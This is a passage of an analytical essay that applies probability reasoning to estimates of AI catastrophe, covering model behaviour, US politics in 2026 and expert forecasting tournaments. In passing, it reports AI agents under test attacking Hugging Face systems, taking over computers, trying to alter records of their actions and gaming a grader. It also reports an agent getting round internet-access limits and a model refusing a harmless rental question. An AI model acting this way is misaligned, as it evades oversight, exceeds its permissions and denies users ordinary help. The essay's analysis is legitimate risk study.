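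But everyday good behaviour shouldn't lower an estimate by much. Companies wouldn't sell a model that constantly misbehaved, so they train it until it looks good, whether or not alignment is hard at a deeper level. Suppose there is a 95% chance that models would behave as cooperatively as today's do if alignment is easy, and an 80% chance if it is hard. Under the crude assumption above, that evidence would lower an estimate of 10% to about 8.6%, and only for someone who hadn't already taken it into account.

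Good behaviour is stronger evidence when nobody trained for it, or when it persists with the safeguards off. The agents that declined to take part in the attack are a small example. They had the same impossible tasks as the others and the same pressure from their peers, and in their reasoning they called the attack unethical. Unfortunately, they were a small minority, so the same evidence also shows how easily those scruples gave way in most of the agents.

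More encouragingly, the agents wrote down their plans openly. They expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but they didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning. For now, reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch it misbehaving, and a model whose reasoning looks innocent is more likely to be innocent. This could change if models learn that people are reading their reasoning.

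### From weak systems to strong ones

Irving calls the good behaviour of today's models only "a little bit of positive evidence" about superintelligence. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models should generalise better, so a model clever enough to be dangerous would understand that "don't be racist" applies to poetry. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a mundane question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but thinks companies rely on it too much.

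Neither story proves much, because Sparrow was weak by today's standards and being too cautious about a rental contract is a very different fault from wanting to take over the world. An AI system could also understand what people mean by good behaviour without being motivated to behave that way, so better generalisation solves only part of the problem.

If the conduct of weak systems says little about strong ones, that has to apply to bad conduct as well as good. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will resemble today's systems in the ways that matter for alignment. If it doesn't, today's evidence is irrelevant and the estimate stays at 10%. The attack then raises the crude estimate to

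0.3 × 14.3% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.3%

instead of 14.3%, and a year without incidents would have lowered it to 7.8% instead of 2.7%. Someone who thinks the attack reveals how superintelligence will behave can't also say that millions of helpful conversations reveal nothing.

An AI system that wants to be trusted has a motive to fake good behaviour, but usually has none to fake bad behaviour. Bad behaviour also proves that a training method can produce it, a possibility that good behaviour doesn't rule out. A serious failure therefore deserves more weight than a single success, but a long run of successes still counts as evidence if a misaligned system would have had something to gain by behaving badly in those situations.

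Models' awareness of being tested makes those situations hard to create. The Hugging Face agents knew they were being tested and reasoned about the grader constantly, which made them behave worse because they were trying to get a good mark from a machine. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested. The agents' conduct in the test therefore isn't a simple guide to ordinary use, where OpenAI's own experiments suggest they would do much less harm. Good conduct in ordinary use also doesn't show how they would behave if they were stuck on a task for days with nobody watching.

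The next models will provide a better test of how well models apply their training to new situations. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If a more capable model stops on an unfamiliar kind of impossible task, even with the usual safeguards off, that would be good evidence that developers can correct this sort of fault as AI improves. If it stops only on tasks that resemble ExploitGym, the training will not have generalised.

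## Do political conditions justify a higher or lower estimate?

Political news matters to an estimate of AI catastrophe only if it changes the chance that someone slows, inspects or stops dangerous development in time. Call the chance of effective limits *r*, the risk of catastrophe with those limits *a*, and the risk without them *b*. Then

*p* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with effective limits (*a*) and 25% without them (*b*). If the chance of effective limits (*r*) is 20%, the overall risk is 22%. If political progress raises that chance to 40%, the overall risk falls to 19%. The change in overall risk always equals the change in *r* multiplied by the gap between *a* and *b*, here 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. The same political news therefore changes people's estimates by different amounts, depending on how much they think limits would reduce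 the risk.

| View | Risk with limits (*a*) | Risk without (*b*) | Estimate at *r* = 20% | Estimate at *r* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Limits would hardly help | 24% | 25% | 24.8% | 24.6% |
| Limits would remove most of the risk | 5% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain without limits | 20% | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| AI is very unlikely to be dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

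Someone who thinks limits on AI would hardly help should barely change their estimate in response to US politics. People as pessimistic about the technology as Yudkowsky and Soares have the most reason to follow politics, because they think little else could prevent a catastrophe. A forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, similarly claims that a serious regulatory regime, even a purely national one, "would probably cut most of the risk".

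Both *r* and *a* depend on what counts as "effective". If it means a worldwide halt with inspections, both are low. If any law requiring audits qualifies, *r* is much higher, but *a* is close to *b*. It would be a mistake to raise *r* because Congress passed an audit law while keeping the value of *a* for a worldwide halt.

### Whose estimates depend on politics?

Hardly anyone publishes all three numbers, but some people have given part of the formula. In November 2026, Christiano said that an AI takeover was something like a coin flip if companies build as fast as they can, which is roughly an estimate of *b*.

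Kokotajlo's view is also conditional. Patel introduced him as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him: "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He expects people to lose control unless they substantially slow down the AI companies, so news that made a slowdown more likely should lower his estimate a good deal. He and Erdil also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

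Mowshowitz mainly considers how politics affects AI timelines. In November he wrote that they would lengthen if AI companies or governments acted together to limit the pace of development. He had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concluded, "We need more time." He didn't attach a probability to this, so we can't tell how much a treaty would change his estimate of the risk.

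In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called the declaration harmful and thought Britain was right to refuse it, but that the US had refused for the wrong reasons. One reader wondered whether to stop saving and spend the money on holidays, with perhaps three to five years left. Another commenter replied that it would be an "overreaction to give up" because politicians and chief executives were behaving like politicians and chief executives. This reply applied the rule against foreseeable updates well, since a person who already expected governments to disappoint had little reason to become more pessimistic when they did.

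Hinton has said more about politics than most, but he hasn't changed his estimate. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that after briefing US senators in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October, an interviewer asked whether the briefing had given him more faith in the political system, and he said he was slightly more optimistic (Huxiu, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). But he added that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI, so they didn't represent Congress.

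He wants companies to prove that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people could still do a lot to prevent extinction, but "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into it.

Hinton could become slightly more hopeful about politics and still give 10% to 20%. If *r* rose by five points in the example above, the estimate would fall by 0.75 points, too little to show in a range that wide. He may also expect progress only after something goes badly wrong. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reports his view that governments may not regulate properly until there is a serious AI incident, comparable to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

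Other people find public alarm about AI encouraging. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, an essay from Simon Fraser University, a writer who favours a pause finds some hope in public support for regulation and in work on legal liability and product standards for AI agents. The writer says these would be trivial obstacles for a superintelligence, but they are "speed bumps" that slow the enormous spending needed to build one. The forum poster whose estimate fell from 5% to 1% also gave public hostility to AI as one reason.

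Robins is the clearest example of someone factoring a political response into his calculation. Seeing companies and officials react to warnings made him more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AI, which partly offset the other changes in his calculation.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025 there was little sign of effective limits on AI. In a Gallup poll that October, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. Yet *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that US federal policy had been removing barriers for the industry, Britain's AI bill had stalled, and the European Union had delayed and slimmed down key parts of its AI Act.

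Then, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known voluntary promise, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by someone who had helped write the original proposal for this kind of company policy, concluded that companies' unilateral promises seem unlikely to hold.

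How much this should raise someone's estimate depends on how much they had trusted the pledge. If they had given it a 10% chance of producing a pause that prevented catastrophe, losing it lowers *r* by at most 10 points and raises their estimate by at most 1.5 points. If they had given the pledge no weight, their estimate should not have changed.

#### September's promises

The public alarm after Coxon's resignation did not win over President Trump. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes" on AI and called agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found no consensus in Congress.

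That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the toughest bill so far. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval before companies could deploy such systems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a court could dissolve a company that broke the law, individuals could face 20 years in prison, and the US would have to seek international agreements. If it worked, a limit like this would make *a* much lower than *b*. But Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, so its introduction hardly changes *r*.

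At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called for the industry to police itself.

The companies' own pauses are better evidence, because they cost money. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run over the summer, so Sanders' office was a little unfair to it in September when it complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their talk of pausing. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models in late September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access. But a company that starts such a pause can end it when it chooses, and its competitors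 can carry on in the meantime.

Reuters also reported, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) had called for something like this just before the summit, citing the two countries' agreement in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement shows that they can settle a narrow question of shared danger, but not that either would accept inspectors in its data centres.

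#### The midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided the election but expects a strong law on advanced AI to pass in the first few months of 2027.

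Voters also backed dozens of local measures to restrict data centres, but these are weaker evidence than they look. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. AP's finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast is more relevant.

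The new majority is large, but *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump can veto its bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, partly because Democrats are divided over licensing and liability. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites the journalist Casey Newton, who notes that Congress never meaningfully regulated social media companies despite years of anger at them after 2016.

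Still, the proposals have become more serious. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

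Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. If Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its rules would take effect in September 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers before then, in 2027.

To see the effect of the delay, treat *r* as the product of three probabilities: that a strong law passes, that the government enforces it well, and that it takes effect in time. Suppose the election raised the chance of passage from 30% to 60%, and the other two probabilities are 50% each. Then *r* rises from 7.5% to 15%, and the estimate in the original example falls from 23.9% to 22.8%. If the same person read METR's report on Anthropic later that month and cut her probability that the law would take effect in time from 50% to 25%, *r* would return to 7.5%,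 and the faster timeline would cancel the entire gain from the election. Someone like Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, could keep most of that gain.

These inputs are invented, but their sizes are plausible. For most people, the politics of 2026 justified a slightly lower estimate in December than in March, when there was no serious federal bill and Anthropic had just dropped its pledge. Anyone whose timelines shortened a lot in November may have had no reason to lower their estimate.

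State laws could fill part of the gap. National Law Review predicts that laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard companies must meet, because the new Congress is unlikely to override them. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits. Its Democratic sponsor now wants to keep the stricter state laws. A binding state law is more reassuring than a federal promise, but states cannot make a treaty with China.

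### Promises and enforced rules

Companies might sign a voluntary accord because they intend to restrain themselves, or because it is good publicity and might head off a law. Suppose the September accord had a 95% chance of being signed if effective limits were on the way, and a 70% chance if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the chance of effective limits from 20% to 25% and lowers the overall estimate of catastrophe from 22% to 21.2%.

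If a regulator blocked the release of a finished model worth billions of dollars and made the decision stick, that would be strong evidence that effective limits are on the way, because governments rarely make a sacrifice this large unless they are serious. Suppose this has a 30% chance of happening if effective limits are coming and only a 3% chance if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so seeing it happen would raise the chance of effective limits from 20% to 71% and lower the estimate of catastrophe to 14.3%.

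The accord will be tested soon, because Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If they do, the next question is whether an auditor can delay a release. Hashim and colleagues also write that the administration already requires approval, in effect, before companies release advanced models. Trump's rhetoric may therefore make his policy look looser than it is, though a future president could quickly drop an informal arrangement.

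Even an enforced rule can fail to cover the incidents it is meant to address. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had never released, so the bill as written probably wouldn't have applied.

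### Warnings that work

A successful warning tends to look mistaken afterwards. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% without limits and 10% with them, while a sceptic puts it at 1% either way. If governments listen to the worried forecaster and impose limits, and no catastrophe happens, many people will conclude that she was an alarmist.

They would be wrong to put much weight on the outcome. She gave survival under limits a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%, so survival favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1. If governments had done nothing and everyone had survived, the ratio would have been 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3. Either way, survival is weak evidence against a 25% forecast, and weaker if people acted on the warning.

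However, if no catastrophe happens, the worried forecaster can always say that her warning prevented it. To rule this out, she should say in advance what would count as limits on AI and give her estimates with and without them. Christiano's coin flip and Kokotajlo's "unless" are useful for this, but Hinton's 10% to 20% doesn't separate the danger of AI from his faith in governments.

Enforcing the limits can produce better evidence. If inspectors test fifty advanced models and find none that deceive them or seek power, the sceptic has a stronger case. If they block several that had concealed serious misbehaviour, the warning looks justified even though nobody died. Events in countries without limits would also provide evidence.

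For the same reason, someone who lowers an estimate because a law has passed hasn't admitted that the old one was too high. If *r* goes up while *a* and *b* stay the same, she thinks AI without limits is as dangerous as before.

A reassuring forecast can also help to make itself wrong. If it convinces voters that the election settled the matter, politicians will feel less pressure to pass laws.

### Partisan feeling

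People's opinions of politicians can easily bias their estimates. *Have we already lost?* lists the Trump administration among its reasons for pessimism. Some of what it cites is relevant, such as officials who openly oppose AI safety work and actions that make international cooperation harder. But it also calls the administration "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic in general". One commenter objected that such name-calling does damage, because nobody can solve a national problem if half the voters believe the people proposing the solution hate them. When another commenter defended the post, the reply began, "You have your tribal allegiances".

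The author's general opinion of the administration might still be relevant, since a chaotic government is probably worse at handling an emergency, but it needs to affect *r* in some specific way. A reader who dislikes Trump can check this by asking how she would have reacted if a Democratic president had signed the same voluntary accord or insisted on approving models before release. A Trump supporter can do the same with the Democrats' bills.

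One fact can also seem to support both conclusions. The series lists the administration's antagonism towards allies as a reason for pessimism, because it makes cooperation less likely. But it also lists antagonism towards Europe as a reason for optimism, because European leaders might now take drastic action against the US if AI threatened a catastrophe. Both effects are possible, so someone who counts only the first because she is already angry with the administration will overstate the risk.

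Partisan approval is just as misleading. Democrats may see the midterms as good news about AI because their side won, but the new Congress could make one kind of limit more likely and another less likely. The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* expects incoming committee chairs to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. That might slow a competitor and give American companies room to be careful, but it might also make it harder to negotiate the treaty that Kokotajlo and Erdil think may be necessary.

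### Could regulation raise the risk?

The formula so far rests on the assumption that limits reduce the risk, but some people think they could increase it. One argument is that if a careful American company stops and a less careful Chinese one overtakes it, the first superintelligence might be more dangerous as a result. The Standard describes the White House as treating any slowdown as a unilateral concession to a rival.

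Another concern is that restrictions will simply move development elsewhere. Cato warns that a national ban on data centres would harm innovation, and points to Google's plan for a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and Elon Musk's interest in putting data centres in space. If companies kept accumulating chips and ideas during a pause, they could also make several years' progress in a rush when it ended. Public anger could produce bad laws too, and a commenter on *Have we already lost?* feared that general hostility to AI might make it harder to pass the specific rules that reduce extinction risk.

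The formula can account for these objections. Suppose limits that cover all the leading countries would cut the risk from 25% to 10%, but limits on American companies alone would raise it to 28%. If the two kinds are equally likely, the average risk with limits is 19%. Doubling the chance of limits from 20% to 40% then lowers the estimate from 23.8% to 22.6%, less than half the reduction in the original example. If there were more than a five in six chance that any limits would apply only to American companies, making limits more likely would raise the estimate.

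That argument should influence which limits to adopt, but it is a weak case against limits in general. American companies could probably slow down somewhat without immediately losing their lead, since the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. Racing may not preserve that lead anyway. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could steal the recipe for the most advanced AI. Hinton told Kennedy he wasn't convinced that the need to beat China justified carrying on regardless. He thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. A requirement to test models or protect them from theft needn't slow a company much, and better security would help against China.

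Moving data centres abroad mostly helps a company avoid rules that apply to the data centres themselves. A law that applies to the company wherever it trains its models is harder to escape, though the company could still relocate entirely. Designing a pause that doesn't end in a rush of AI development is more difficult. The pause would have to limit chip stockpiling and secret research as well as the training of new models, and someone would have to verify that companies were complying.

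Timing is the hardest part of the disagreement to resolve. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and the subtitle of his discussion with Kokotajlo gives a reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A premature pause could use up public patience before the dangerous systems arrive. Erdil expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, which would leave time for public understanding to improve. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, people might understand the stakes only after the chance to pause has gone.

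## Do experts' estimates carry information, and do they follow the evidence?

Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move an estimate, but not what the estimate should be to begin with. Many critics argue that p(doom) figures have no sound starting point, because nobody has data, a tested model or a track record to base one on.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In *The newsletter at a glance*, they sum up its theme as "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They argue that a sceptic could be obliged to accept a forecast based on past frequencies, like an insurer's estimate of how often houses burn down, or on a well-tested theory, like an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's path. Forecasts of AI extinction have neither basis, so they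 rest on the forecaster's personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for anyone else to adopt.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same contrast with plane crashes, whose odds come from over a century of aviation data. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, goes further, saying that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", since each one depends on assumptions nobody can test (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026).

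None of these figures is a measurement, as the critics say, but people often forecast one-off events without a table of frequencies, such as whether two countries will go to war, and some do it reliably better than others. Parts of the extinction question can also be studied. Vermeer and his colleagues did this themselves in 2025, when they examined whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to Breakthrough Journal, they ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads, but found the climate route plausible because an AI might secretly make huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The journal reasonably asks why an AI that could commandeer factories for that couldn't also build more warheads. Arguments like this can change a careful person's estimate, which suggests that the estimate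 carries some information.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Mounk), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad that people research them.

### Huang against Hinton

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same objection in September 2026. He told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science. He then put the chance of it happening by 2030 at zero himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. He later said of Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," in a podcast quoted by Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026).

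Huang's main evidence against Hinton was a failed forecast. As 凤凰网 reports it, he said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students. What Hinton said in 2016 was somewhat weaker, that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Huang says that AI now analyses scans better than people do, and that hospitals need more radiologists as a result, because faster reading lets them treat more patients. By Huang's account, then, Hinton was roughly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about what would follow, which is a good reason to doubt his sense of how quickly a new ability changes the world.

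Hinton mostly concedes the point about science. Axios reports that he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". He has also said that his figure is meant to convey seriousness, not to predict. But he thinks Huang is guessing too. According to 凤凰网, he says everyone relies on intuition here, and people's intuitions tend to match their financial interests.

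Huang's 0% is harder to defend than Hinton's 10%. If the lack of data rules out 10%, it also rules out 0%. No evidence could raise a probability of zero, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Huang may only have meant that a catastrophe by 2030 is very unlikely, which is a common opinion. Hinton's estimate was for ten years, so the two estimates cover partly different periods.

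### Decisions without a stated number

Refusing to name a probability doesn't get anyone out of using one. Suppose a company can delay a new model at a cost of $10 billion, and the delay would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. Put the cost of a catastrophe at $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's output and surely too low. The delay is worth its price if

*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

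which is true whenever *p* is above 0.1%. A regulator who accepts the other figures and waves the model through is acting as if the risk is below 0.1%, even if she thinks p(doom) is nonsense.

The same calculation shows why the exact figure often doesn't matter. People who put the risk at 2% and those who put it at 50% should both want this delay, though they will disagree about far more expensive measures, such as stopping all development for a decade.

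A better objection, from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), is that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that learned the true risk of AI catastrophe was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against a rogue system, a terrorist or a war.

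This is a good argument against exchanging single percentages, but it also supports giving each route and step its own probability. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends numbers on similar grounds in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that a shared set of probabilities gives people something definite to disagree with and lets them say what they think the forecasters missed.

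### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to get such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger's institute ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers knew the method was poorly suited to the subject. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments depend on quick feedback about accuracy, which existential risk doesn't provide.

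The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
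|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who also answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 (later survey) | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 (later survey) | 3% | 7% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument "neither side materially moved the other's views". They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians sifting through clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts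 for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Another explanation is that many participants hardly argued. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, one participant says that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, at a level "barely above" that of ordinary people on the internet. Another complains that the worried side had only a surface understanding of machine learning. Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describe hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that a slow comment thread among strangers changes few minds, but it is weaker evidence of whether the arguments could change more minds in better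 conditions.

The last two rows of the table help explain the gap between the two groups. When both groups assume AGI by 2070, their estimates rise, but the experts' is still six times the superforecasters', so the disagreement isn't mainly about whether AGI is coming. Extending the deadline by a century narrows the gap more. The superforecasters triple their estimate while the experts hardly change theirs, and the ratio falls to a little over two. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from different views of how quickly AGI would lead to extinction. This evidence is only suggestive, because the samples are small, with about 23 experts, and the later survey used a looser definition of extinction.

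The organisers also tried to judge long-range forecasts without waiting for 2100. They asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who did it best. The best predictors gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of the experts, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the experts. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than the experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group whose members often talk to each other, so their accuracy may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than knowledge of AI.

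The two groups were much closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

### What would change their minds?

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), gives the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Again, neither group moved much towards the other.

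The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by about one point.

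It may seem odd that anyone could expect the gap to close at all, since a rational person can't expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction. But she can expect the other side to be surprised. Say a worried forecaster at 20% sees an even chance that evaluators find such a system, and would go to 22% if they do and 18% if they don't. On average she expects to stay at 20%. A sceptic who sees only a 10% chance of that finding expects her to end up at

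0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 18% = 18.4%.

If the sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.6% on a positive finding, she expects his average estimate to rise too, but only to about 0.3%. So she expects the gap between them to narrow by 0.2 points, while he expects it to narrow by 1.6, nearly all of it because her estimate falls. With these invented inputs, the average of the two expectations is 0.9 points, close to what the institute found.

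A one-point change out of twenty means that in 2023 the groups could name hardly any question that was likely to be answered by 2030 and would settle their argument. That gives little reason to expect the next few years' news to produce agreement. It is also a reason to be wary of people who claim that this year's events vindicated them, since few of them would have agreed beforehand that such events were a fair test. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents took over computers that nobody had given them, but OpenAI could still stop them, so the attack only partly met the METR crux.

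The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Like the tournament's figures for 2200, this suggests that the groups disagree about how fast the world will change. Sceptics tend to think that it changes slowly and that people will notice and respond.

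### Who has been right so far?

Both groups in the tournament also answered questions about the near future, and those can be marked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. On AI, these are the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
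| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average across the four results, the experts gave what happened 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. For someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress, that likelihood ratio raises her trust in the experts from 50% to about 72%. Multiplying the four ratios would count the same fact, that language models improved quickly, four times.

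Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in the fields they follow, and with AI they happened to be right.

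The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of every long-term risk it checked, which is the result that matters most for p(doom). The test is weak, because it had only 38 questions and the participants were similarly accurate. Still, it doesn't support the sceptics' popular argument that good forecasters know better than to worry, or the argument from worried people that those who understood AI progress were the ones who saw the danger.

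Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events. On the questions that have been settled, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, which counts against Shendruk's objection that such averages turn many baseless numbers into one baseless number.

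If the superforecasters' only error was to expect AGI too late, their own answers suggest that even certainty that it will arrive by 2070 should raise their median estimate from about 0.2% to 1%. That is a large change in the odds, but it would still leave them far below the experts. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on a panel it surveyed in 2026 is also substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress should expect their next forecast to be too low as well, and raise it to compensate.

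Harford describes a project that could build a more relevant record. The project, which involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, has AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters are likely enough that people can check the forecasts. The AI systems put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Even a perfect record on small disasters wouldn't establish that forecasts of an AI takeover are reliable, because an AI that causes a billion-pound accident may fail in quite different ways from one that takes over.

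### Surveys of AI researchers

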